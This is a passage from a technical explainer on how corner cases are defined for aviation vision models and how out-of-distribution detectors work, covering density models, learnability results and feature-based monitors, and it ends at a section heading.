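This approach spares developers from listing parameters. It also offers a clear remedy, since an input stops being a corner case once developers add similar data to the training set. But adding data doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. Ten images of snowy runways among 12,000 of clear ones might change the model very little. The definition also requires a way to estimate the probability of an image, which is itself difficult.

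Some dangerous situations don't fit the scheme because the relevant information isn't in the image. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of driving slowly past parked cars because a child might run out. Every object in the image is familiar, and the danger isn't visible. They leave such cases, which depend on earlier images or general knowledge, to future work.

#### The model's errors

A corner case can also be an input that a particular model is likely to get wrong when the error matters. One way to express this is with a weighted loss:

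E[w × L] > τ

L measures how bad the model's error is, w measures how much the input matters for the task, E is the expected value, and τ is a threshold the team chooses.

Suppose L is 1 if the model misses the runway in an image and 0 if it finds it. The team sets w to 1 at 3 nautical miles from the runway and to 10 over the last 500 metres, with a threshold of 2. If the model has a 30% chance of missing the runway, the expected loss multiplied by w is 0.3 for the distant image and 3 for the close one, so only the close image is a corner case.

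This definition covers problems at every stage of machine learning. Wrong labels in the training data, an unsuitable model design or a mismatch between training and use can each make an ordinary-looking image a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues object that the weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on the model, so retraining could change which images qualify. During a landing, a monitor would also have to estimate the expected loss without knowing the correct answer. If the model is confidently wrong, that estimate may be low.

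### One image under each definition

In a hypothetical approach, the weather is clear and every angle and distance is in range. A thin layer of snow covers the runway, but the markings are still readable. The sun is just above the horizon and shines into the camera.

Under EASA's definitions, the label depends on what the team wrote down:

- If the list includes neither the runway surface nor the height of the sun, the image counts as nominal data. It is really a novelty if the team should have excluded snow.
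- If the list includes only the surface, and snow is allowed but rare, the image is an edge case.
- If the list includes both, and both values are allowed but rare, it is a corner case.
- If the list allows only dry and wet surfaces, it is an outlier.

The other definitions produce further answers:

| Definition | Compares the image with | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Kaakai and colleagues | The limits of the ODD | A corner case if snow depth and sun height are both exactly at a limit |
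| Bolte and colleagues | What an observer could predict | Not a corner case, because there is no unexpected object |
| Breitenstein and colleagues | Normal conditions in the world | A domain-level case for the snow and a pixel-level case for the sun |
| Schmidt and colleagues | The training data | A covariate corner case, unless the training data included similar images |
| Weighted loss | The model's errors | A corner case only if the model is likely to misread it at a point that matters |

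Suppose the team adds 5,000 images of snowy runways in low sun and retrains the model. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, the image is no longer a corner case. Breitenstein and colleagues' labels stay the same, and so do EASA's unless the team also changes the ODD. Under the weighted loss, whether the image is still a corner case depends on whether the retraining worked.

These definitions serve different purposes. Comparing inputs with the training data helps a team decide what data to collect next, while comparing them with the ODD shows whether the aircraft is operating as its designers intended. A requirement to "detect corner cases" should therefore state which definition it uses. Otherwise, two engineers could test the same detector on different images and both claim to have followed the requirement.

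### How developers write and measure an ODD

Many teams start by describing the operating conditions in a table. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) offer a tabular language for this in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. It is used to describe the conditions first for the whole system and then in more detail for the part that contains the model.

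A few rows for the runway system might look like this, with invented values:

| Parameter | Allowed values | Expected distribution | Source during flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 10° left to 10° right | 95% within 3° of level | Aircraft instruments |
| Height of the sun | At least 5° above the horizon | 4% below 10° | Date, time and position |
| Runway surface | Dry or wet | 80% dry, 20% wet | Airport report |
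| Average brightness | 60 to 200 | Measured on the training images | Camera image |

Such a table shows reviewers what the team assumed, so they can notice, for example, that snow is missing and ask why. The team can also check its training data against the table, as Dario and colleagues did with the landing cone.

Werner and colleagues tested their method on a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task. The MLEAP consortium classes data for such systems as low-dimensional and tabular. The result is encouraging for models whose inputs are already parameters, but it does not show how well the method would work for images.

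Carmakers have developed description languages that both people and software can read. Kaakai and colleagues mention one that uses structured natural language. They also mention an approach that divides an ODD into smaller regions, each with its own limits and validation tests. Developers can describe individual corner cases in a similar way. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), machine-readable descriptions can help them check which cases a data set covers, generate variations in simulation and decide which sensors best detect a given case.

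Teams also measure properties directly on the image, such as average brightness, which is the mean of the pixel values, and contrast, which is often measured as their standard deviation. Software can compute both for every image in flight without human judgement. But if the painted cross on a closed runway covers 0.5% of the image and raises those pixels from 60 to 240, the average brightness rises by only 0.9, far less than the change from a passing cloud.

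The MLEAP consortium tested various methods for checking whether tabular and image data sets are complete and representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect the answer, and no method isolated even a few of them. The consortium concluded that no single method was sufficient and that experts still had to interpret the results. The developers of the Visual Landing System reviewed the parameter list and then added ODIN, a detector that works on whole images and doesn't use the list.

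## Can an out-of-distribution input be defined as an improbable one?

A detector that works on whole images needs a definition of "unusual" that doesn't depend on a list of parameters. Schmidt and colleagues defined a corner case as an image with almost no probability under the distribution of the training data. The natural way to build a detector from this definition is to estimate that distribution and flag every image that has low probability under it. The reasoning is that a model probably saw few examples like these in training, so nobody should rely on its answer. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues credit this approach to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, among others, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018).

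For continuous inputs, the quantity to estimate is a density, p(x), which is probability per unit of volume. Suppose 90% of runway images have an average brightness spread evenly between 100 and 140, and the other 10% lie evenly between 140 and 240. The density is 0.9/40 = 0.0225 in the darker range and 0.1/100 = 0.001 in the brighter one, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag the brighter images. That seems reasonable in one dimension, but with thousands of dimensions, the highest density can lie where inputs practically never occur.

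### Density and volume

Imagine a camera that produces random images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each of the 12,288 values varies independently around mid-grey and follows a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of an image x is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) × e^(−r²/2)

where d is 12,288 and r is the distance from the plain grey image at the centre, so that r² = x_1² + … + x_d². The density is highest at the centre and falls as r grows.

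To find out where the images lie, add up the squares. Each x_i² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so r² has a mean of 12,288 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 12,288), or about 157. The distance r is therefore about √12,288 ≈ 111, with a spread of about 157/(2 × 111) ≈ 0.7. Nearly every image lies between 108 and 114 from the centre. Yet the density at the centre is higher than the density at a distance of 111 by a factor of

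e^(12,288/2) = e^6,144

which is a number with 2,669 digits.

The reason is that the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1). The share of images at that distance is therefore proportional to r^(d−1) × e^(−r²/2), which peaks at r = √(d−1), again about 111. A ball with half that radius has only 1/2^12,288 of the volume. The density is far higher near the centre than at this distance, but the central region has so little volume that the camera practically never produces a plain grey image.

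Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence will almost certainly never occur, because almost all the probability is spread across the vast number of sequences with about 600 heads.

A detector that flagged low-density inputs would give this camera's plain grey image the most normal score possible. A real camera in thick cloud produces a similar image.

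Information theorists call the region where samples do land the typical set. They define it with the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. An input belongs to the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small margin ε. For the Gaussian camera, this simplifies to ½|r² − d| ≤ ε, which describes a thin shell at a distance of about 111. The left-hand side is below 160 for about 95% of the camera's images and 6,144 for the plain grey one. A test based on the typical set can therefore flag an image because its density is too high.

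### Foreign images with higher densities

Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar problem with real images. They trained Glow, a model that converts an image into Gaussian noise by reversible steps and can therefore calculate the image's density exactly. The training images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the test images came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

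Papers on such models call the density of an image its likelihood and often report it in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of dimensions, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the density of the house numbers was about 2^3,300 times as high. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

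The same problem appeared with other models and another pair of collections. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, gave 2.96 bits per dimension for new clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Two other kinds of image model put the collections in the same wrong order. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped. The problem did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

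When the same model was trained on CIFAR-10 and used to generate images, it never produced anything resembling a house number. The two results are compatible because probability is density multiplied by volume. If the region of house-number images were half as wide as the region of photographs along each of the 3,072 dimensions, its volume would be smaller by a factor of 2^3,072. At slightly less than half the width, the difference in volume would cancel the difference in density.

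### Why the densities are too high

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. For a simplified version of Glow, they estimated the difference in average log density between house numbers and photographs as

(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

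The three numbers measure how much more the photographs vary in each colour channel. The a values come from the trained model, and σ² is the variance of its Gaussian noise. Squares can't be negative, so the house numbers should get higher densities than the photographs almost regardless of how training goes. The formula is approximate and assumes that the two collections have equal averages, but the researchers confirmed one prediction based on it, that an image's density rises when all its pixel values move closer to mid-grey.

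Another explanation is that simple images are easier to compress. An ideal compression program based on the model would need −log₂ p(x) bits for an image x, give or take a constant for rounding. A flat colour needs very few bits, and a house number on a plain wall needs fewer than a horse in a field. On this view, the density largely measures how complicated an image is.

Low-dimensional structure may also contribute. Photographs can't vary freely in 3,072 directions, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. If the model concentrates part of its probability in a very thin layer around simple images, the density there can be very high even though the layer's total probability is negligible.

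The model's density may also be wrong. House numbers may have zero probability under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, in which case a perfect model would detect them. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, discuss work that reaches this conclusion by assuming that the two distributions never overlap. They doubt this assumption because even slight Gaussian noise would make every image possible under both.

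If the models fit badly, better models should solve the problem, but if variance or volume is responsible, a better density estimate could reproduce the same error.

### Attempts at repair

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the typical set into a test for batches of images:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images.
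2. Draw many random batches of normal images that the model did not train on, and calculate how far each batch's average lies from H.
3. Set ε so that 99% of these batches pass.
4. Flag a new batch if its average differs from H by more than ε.

The test detected house numbers that a simple density threshold would have missed, but the results varied greatly between models and collections. PixelCNN, in the last row below, predicts an image one pixel at a time. NotMNIST consists of letters in various typefaces, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

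| Model and its training images | Foreign images | Flagged, batches of 2 | Flagged, batches of 10 | Flagged, batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The false alarm rate was at most 5% in every case. In the last row, the densities of clothing and letters overlapped almost completely, so no test based on them could separate the two. The same happened when the researchers trained Glow on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, which shows that an out-of-distribution image can have exactly the density expected of an in-distribution one.

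Batches are also a problem for a landing system because the test assumes that the images are independent. At 30 images a second, ten images take only a third of a second to collect, but consecutive images of one approach are nearly identical, so ten of them provide little more information than one.

Another repair is to use a likelihood ratio. The detector divides the density p(x) by the density q(x) from a second, "background" model and flags images where the ratio is low. Developers can train the background model on corrupted copies of the training images, so that it learns general properties such as smoothness but not the objects. A plain wall then has a high density under both models, so the division largely removes the advantage of being simple. A compression program can also serve as the background model, which corrects directly for the complexity of the image.

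If low-dimensional structure explains the high densities of out-of-distribution images, a detector could estimate each image's local dimension, the number of directions in which it can vary while remaining probable. The detector would then flag images with high density but very low local dimension, because they occupy almost no volume. The estimate comes from the trained model, so it could be wrong for the same unfamiliar images.

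Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of one reported repair, a score that combines the densities from several models. Reviewing the field later in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) write that density methods often perform worse than classifier-based methods and can require more computation.

### Density depends on the coordinates

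Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection that applies even if the density is exactly right. A different camera setting would record the same scene with different pixel values. If the conversion between the two sets of values is reversible, they contain the same information. A sound detector with unlimited data should therefore flag the same scenes in both versions, but a density threshold might flag different ones.

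The runway images have a density of 0.0225 at brightness 100 to 140 and 0.001 at brightness 140 to 240. A new camera setting could compress the highlights, leaving values up to 140 unchanged and squeezing those between 140 and 240 into the range from 140 to 144. If the camera doesn't round the values, software can undo this change exactly. The brighter images still make up 10% of the total, but they now share a range 4 units wide, so their density is 0.1/4 = 0.025. They have gone from the lowest density to the highest, although the runways haven't changed.

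The general rule for a reversible change of coordinates f is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′ is the slope of f. In the compressed range the slope is 0.04, and 0.001/0.04 = 0.025. With many dimensions, the slope becomes the factor by which f changes a small volume around x.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive throughout the space of possible inputs, and that space has no holes or dents, a reversible change of coordinates can give every input almost any density. The change need only affect one dimension. The typicality test has the same weakness. With at least two dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the data follow a Gaussian in some set of coordinates is therefore not enough to identify the abnormal inputs.

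They also built an example from ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and a few are one particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but both methods pick out the dark grey ones. Black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as white ones, but they are spread over 1,000 times the volume of colour values, so black and white have the same density.

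One can fairly object that nobody chooses coordinates to fool a detector, and that the camera on a given aircraft has a fixed format. The proof shows that density's success depends on the format, not that density fails in every format. Engineers usually choose the format for other reasons, such as making pictures look good to people. The proof also assumes continuous values, whereas stored pixel values are whole numbers with actual probabilities, which a reversible recoding can't change. But those probabilities still depend on how finely the camera divides the range of brightness.

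Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because a change of coordinates divides p(x) and q(x) by the same factor, which cancels. But someone has to choose q, and that choice is effectively a guess about what unusual inputs look like. Le Lan and Dinh note that even a plain density threshold involves such a guess, since it is equivalent to thresholding a likelihood ratio with a uniform q. In the brightness example, changing the camera's setting makes a uniform q non-uniform.

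### Learning from normal inputs alone

A density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so one could define unusual inputs as those outside the support of the distribution, the region where normal inputs can occur. One would then have to learn where that region ends from a limited number of normal examples, which is difficult.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this is possible. They consider a family of rules, each of which either assigns an input to a known class or flags it. The risk of a rule h is

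R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

where R_in is its average error on normal inputs, R_out is its average error on unusual ones, and α is the share of inputs that are unusual. The training procedure sees only normal examples and must work for a whole collection of situations, each consisting of a normal distribution and an unusual one. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the procedure's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that any rule in the family can achieve. It must do so at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection and, in the stronger version they mostly use, for every α.

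If the collection contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any family that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into normal and flagged, because normal and unusual inputs can overlap. Suppose hazy images make up 20% of normal inputs and 20% of unusual ones, and look the same in both. If 10% of all inputs are unusual, passing the hazy images produces errors on 2% of inputs and flagging them produces errors on 18%. If 90% are unusual, these figures are reversed. The best rule therefore depends on α, the share of inputs that are unusual, which can't be determined from normal examples.

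Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold whenever detection is learnable:

min R_α = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out

Here "min" is the lowest value that rules in the family can reach or approach. In the hazy example, one rule could pass every normal input and classify it correctly, and another could flag every input. The right-hand side is then zero and the left-hand side is 2%, so the condition fails.

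Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable across all situations without overlap if three assumptions hold:

- For every input, the family contains at least one rule that flags it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can pass.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can do this for three points but not for four.

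Neural networks of a fixed size generally satisfy these assumptions when their inputs are continuous. Detection is harder than ordinary classification in this sense, because a finite VC dimension normally makes classification learnable. Suppose no training image shows a runway on a salt flat. Such runways might be rare but in-distribution, or they might be out-of-distribution. The training images could be identical in both cases, but the correct answers differ. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, proves a similar result for AUROC, so measuring success without a threshold doesn't help.

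Fang and colleagues also identify restrictions that make detection learnable. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite, and normal and unusual inputs still don't overlap. The number of possible digital images is finite, though enormous. But for a detector that only separates normal from unusual inputs, the family of rules must then contain practically every way of dividing those images into two groups, and no real network could represent them all.

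A more useful restriction allows only finitely many normal distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest achievable error both on normal inputs and on every kind of unusual input that might occur with them. A team could plausibly meet this condition if it knew which camera it was using and wanted to detect only blank or badly corrupted images. The researchers conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

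Fang and colleagues had asked for a number of training examples that would be sufficient in every situation. Garov and Chaudhuri later studied a weaker goal, in which the number can depend on the situation, so nobody can state it in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap is not enough. If half of all inputs are unusual, every training procedure has an expected error of at least 25% in some situation without overlap.

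They also disproved a conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some rule in the family made no errors. Their counterexample uses rules that pass every number from 0 to 1 except one. If the excluded number is the only unusual input, no finite sample of the others reveals which number it is. Further restrictions do help:

| Restriction, in addition to no overlap | What it would mean for runway images | Is detection learnable? |
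|---|---|---|
| A gap of known size between normal and unusual inputs | Every unusual image differs from every normal one by more than a known amount | Yes |
| A density, for either kind of input, that changes gradually at a known maximum rate | For normal images, they become rarer towards the edge of the normal region | Yes |
| A convex region of normal inputs | Any blend of two normal images is also normal | No, with two or more dimensions |
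| A convex region and a density for normal inputs | Blends are normal, and images don't pile up on the region's edge | Yes, but nobody can state the number of examples in advance |

Under the restrictions in the first two rows, a team can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, if it also knows a limit on the size of the normal region. Convexity seems implausible for photographs, because a blend of two runway images looks like a double exposure.

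If every unusual input is known to be more than a distance τ from every normal one, a simple detector can pass any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unusual input, and its false alarm rate falls as the training set grows. However, it can need an enormous number of examples. If normal inputs extend over 10τ in each dimension, placing one example every τ takes a million examples for inputs with six parameters and 10^12,288 for 64 by 64 RGB images. Real images fill only a small part of that space, so they would need fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't give the number.

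### Choosing which differences matter

The gap also depends on how one measures distance. Adding the painted cross, which barely changed the runway image's average brightness, moves a 64 by 64 image about 1,400 in straight-line distance between pixel values. Brightening the whole image by 20 levels moves it about 2,200. By this measure, slightly stronger sunlight changes the image more than the cross that marks the runway as closed. A detector strict enough to flag the cross would also flag the brighter image, unless the training set contained a similar one.

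The distribution of the training images doesn't determine which differences matter, so someone has to decide that the cross does and the sunlight doesn't. That decision is separate from whether the model would misread either image. Developers can make it by using a background model, by providing examples of inputs they want to flag, or by measuring distance in a classifier's internal features instead of in pixels.

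## How do detectors work?

Most detectors compute a score from a few measured properties of the image, the model's output, or the model's intermediate values, which is simpler than estimating the density of a whole image. In the formulas below, a higher score S(x) means a more unusual input x, though some papers reverse the sign.

Developers usually set the threshold by scoring normal inputs that they kept out of training and picking the value that 95% of the scores stay below. This step requires no unusual inputs, but the choice of normal inputs matters. Dario and colleagues used 22 runways for training and 5 others for validation, because images of the same runway are too similar to split at random. If the same runways had been in both sets, the validation images would have had unrealistically low scores. The threshold would then have been too low, and the detector would have raised false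 alarms at new airports.

Many detectors are "post-hoc", meaning developers can add them to a finished model without retraining it. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, point out that retraining is often impractical for large models, some of which were trained on data that isn't public. Because the model doesn't change, earlier tests of its accuracy still apply.

### Measuring the image itself

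The simplest detectors never use the model. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each runway image: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), the amount of edges, and entropy. Entropy describes how varied the pixel values are:

H = −Σ_k p_k × log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of pixels with value k. A flat grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 grey levels equally often has 8 bits. The detector works in three steps:

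1. Compute the four properties for every training image.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values with a minimum and a maximum, to each property. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, such as the outer 1%.
3. In operation, flag an image if any of its four properties is outside the limits.

If each pair of limits excludes 1% of normal images, the four pairs together exclude between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the excluded images overlap. The method takes little computation, and an engineer can see which property caused an alarm. The plain grey image from inside a cloud has an entropy close to zero, so this method would also flag it, although a density threshold would pass it.

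However, the four numbers contain almost no information about an image's content. For example, turning a runway image upside down changes none of them. Two shifts can also cancel out, as when snow brightens a scene that dusk has darkened.

An autoencoder uses the whole image. It is a network with an encoder C, which compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it on normal images only. The score is the average squared error:

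S(x) = ‖x − D(C(x))‖² / d

where d is the number of values in the image. A short list has room only for patterns that were common in training, so the decoder should rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

Averaging the squared error over all pixels can hide a small object. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds the closed runway without its painted cross. The cross covers 0.5% of the image and its pixels are wrong by 180 levels, which adds 0.005 × 180² = 162 to the score. An ordinary image scores higher, at 13² = 169, if the decoder blurs the grass so that every pixel is wrong by 13 levels. A decoder may also rebuild uniform fog almost perfectly without having trained on it, because fog is so simple. Breitenstein and colleagues report that, for unknown objects, reconstruction tends to give less meaningful results than other approaches.

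### Scoring the model's output

The oldest output-based method in common use is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = 1 − max_i p_i

One detector requires only a trained classifier and flags any input for which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for later methods to beat. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits usually received higher confidence, so a threshold could separate most of the noise from the digits.

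Softmax discards useful information about the overall level of the raw scores, usually called logits. If all the logits change by the same amount, the shares computed from them stay the same. For example, two images might have logits for "runway", "road" and "river" of (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5). The second list is the first with 6 subtracted from each value, so both give a softmax confidence of 0.9995.

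The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_i e^(z_i)

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 2, 1 | 4, −4, −5 |
| Σ e^(z_i) | 22,037 | 54.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Energy | −10.0 | −4.0 |

Higher energy means a more unusual input, so a threshold of −7 would pass the first image and flag the second. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

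The two scores are closely related:

log(max_i p_i) = E(x) + max_i z_i

For normal images, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so adding the two cancels much of the difference a detector could use.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of normal images because it raises the logit of the correct class. They also interpret energy as a stand-in for density. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax shares, so adding 6 to every logit of one image would lower its energy by 6 without changing the loss. Training therefore tends to give normal images low energy but doesn't guarantee it, so developers have to check each model.

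ODIN, another output-based method, divides the logits by a number called the temperature and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The temperature alone can't separate the two images in the table, since their logits differ only by a constant.

All these scores are limited by what the classifier has learned to distinguish. If it has learned only to tell runways from roads and rivers, a cross painted on a runway may not lower the "runway" logit.

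### Using the model's internal features

Shortly before the output, a typical classifier represents the image as a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, called its features. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of them:

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where h is the list of features and w_i and b_i are the weights and the constant for class i. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, cite an experiment that exploited these directions to produce images unlike any normal ones, about which the classifier remained confident. Detectors that use the features can respond to such changes.

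When a detector uses the model's own features or outputs, an alarm may mean either that the input is unusual or that the model has misread an ordinary one. For this reason, Dario and colleagues count all such detectors as monitors of the model scope, and reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input.

#### Mahalanobis distance

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a detector that models the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

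S(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A deviation adds more to this distance if normal inputs vary little in that direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 3 in the first gives a squared distance of 3²/2² = 2.25, and a deviation of 2 in the second gives 2²/0.5² = 16. The second input is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but much more unusual.

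The original method also altered the input slightly and combined scores from several layers of the network. According to Müller and Hein, most later versions use only the features just before the logits.

Σ is hard to estimate. With 2,000 features, it contains about two million separate values. If there are fewer training examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the formula fails. Even with enough examples, the estimate partly fits random variation in the training set. For Gaussian data with 2,000 features and 5,000 examples, the training examples lie about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the fitted centre, but new examples from the same distribution lie about 58 away. A threshold set on the training examples would therefore reject nearly every new input.

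Examples held back from training give a better threshold, but an unusual input must then be further from the normal data to exceed it. In simulations for *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) found that outliers were distinguishable only beyond a distance of about 62, which fell to about 50 with 20,000 examples. Detecting inputs that differ only slightly from normal ones therefore takes a lot of data.

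Developers often use one covariance matrix for all classes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that with ten equally large classes, this provides ten times as many examples for estimating the matrix. The runway model has only one class, so sharing a matrix wouldn't help. The 6,410 training images used by Dario and colleagues show only 22 runways, so they provide much less information than one would expect from that many images.

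Sharing also assumes that every class varies in the same way, and the whole method assumes that the features are Gaussian. Müller and Hein found that neither assumption held for several widely used models. If a class were Gaussian, its feature lists would all have about the same length, just as nearly all the random images in the Gaussian camera example lay about 111 from the centre. But the lengths varied widely, and inputs with short feature lists received low scores whether or not they were normal. The detector often missed plain black images because they produce weak responses throughout the network and hence short feature lists.

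Their remedy is to divide each feature list by its length before calculating anything else:

h′ = h / ‖h‖

Another variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. It works like the likelihood ratios for density models, with the single Gaussian as the background model.

#### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also compare an input directly with stored training examples, which avoids any assumption about the shape of the cloud. In the version that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developers divide the features of every training image by their length and store them. The score is the distance from the new image's features to the k-th closest stored ones:

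S(x) = ‖h′ − h′_(k)‖

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" used k = 50 nearest neighbours for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. A larger k stops a single odd training image from making everything near it seem normal. In video, though, all 50 neighbours could be consecutive images of one approach, so keeping only one image from every few seconds would help.

The method has to keep the training features in memory. Features for the runway model's 6,410 images would take about 13 megabytes at 512 per image, but those for a million images would take about 8 gigabytes at 2,048 per image. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds for databases of billions of images, but an aircraft computer may be slower than theirs.

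Dividing the features by their length was essential because distances between the unmodified features of a standard classifier worked poorly. The main limitation is that the features may not represent the relevant difference. If training never rewarded the model for telling open runways from closed ones, the two may have nearly the same features, and no distance measure will help.

#### ViM

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features with logits. Normal features usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so Wang and colleagues measure how far an input strays into the directions that normal inputs barely use:

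1. Shift the features so that the constants b_i drop out of the logits.
2. Find the D directions in which the training features vary most. *In or Out?* (2023) uses D = 1,000 for models with at least 2,048 features.
3. Remove the part of the new input's features that lies in those directions. The length of what is left is the residual, r.
4. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr is on average as large as the largest logit on the training images. Treat αr as the logit of an extra class for unusual inputs.
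5. Use the softmax share of that extra class as the score:

S(x) = e^(αr) / (Σ_i e^(z_i) + e^(αr))

Suppose two images both have the logits (10, 2, 1), so neither softmax nor energy can separate them. If α is 5, residuals of 1.6 and 2.6 give extra logits of 8 and 13, and scores of 12% and 95%.

ViM ranks inputs in the same order as E(x) + αr, the energy score plus a correction for unusual features. The correction uses information that is lost when the model converts features into logits, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes. It takes about as much computation as the model's last layer. ViM can still miss an unusual input if its features stay within the common directions and one class has a high logit.

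#### Clipping extreme activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unusual images often produce a few very large feature values, which then raise the logits. Their method caps every feature before computing the logits:

h̄_j = min(h_j, c)

It then applies a score such as energy to the new logits. Imagine a model with four features in which the largest logit is twice their sum:

| Image | Features | Logit before | Features with c = 1 | Logit after |
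|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Unusual | 0.1, 0.2, 4.5, 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 0.1 | 2.8 |

Before clipping, the unusual image seems more normal than the normal one. After clipping, the order is correct.

The cap is usually the 90th percentile of feature values on normal images. A much lower cap removes information that the classifier needs. At the 10th percentile, the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier fell from 75% to 1%. Developers can avoid losing accuracy by using the clipped features only for detection. The researchers chose the percentile using random-noise images, which are a kind of unusual input. Clipping does not help detect unusual images whose features are all of ordinary size.

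#### Box abstraction

A box-abstraction monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature on normal inputs. It accepts an input if

l_j ≤ h_j ≤ u_j for every feature j

where l_j and u_j are the recorded limits. One box around all the data would be very loose, so developers usually divide the examples into groups and draw a box around each. An input outside every box triggers an alarm. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced the idea for classifiers, with good results on new classes at low computing cost.

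Dario and colleagues built their boxes from the logits that the runway model produced for each rectangle it drew, keeping only those from correct detections. The monitor therefore learned which logits are typical of correct detections.

Boxes contain a lot of empty space. A round cluster fills 79% of the box around it in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten, so an input can be far from every training example and still be inside the box. A single extreme training example can also stretch a box. Dividing the training examples into more groups makes the boxes tighter but causes more false alarms.

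### Training with unusual examples

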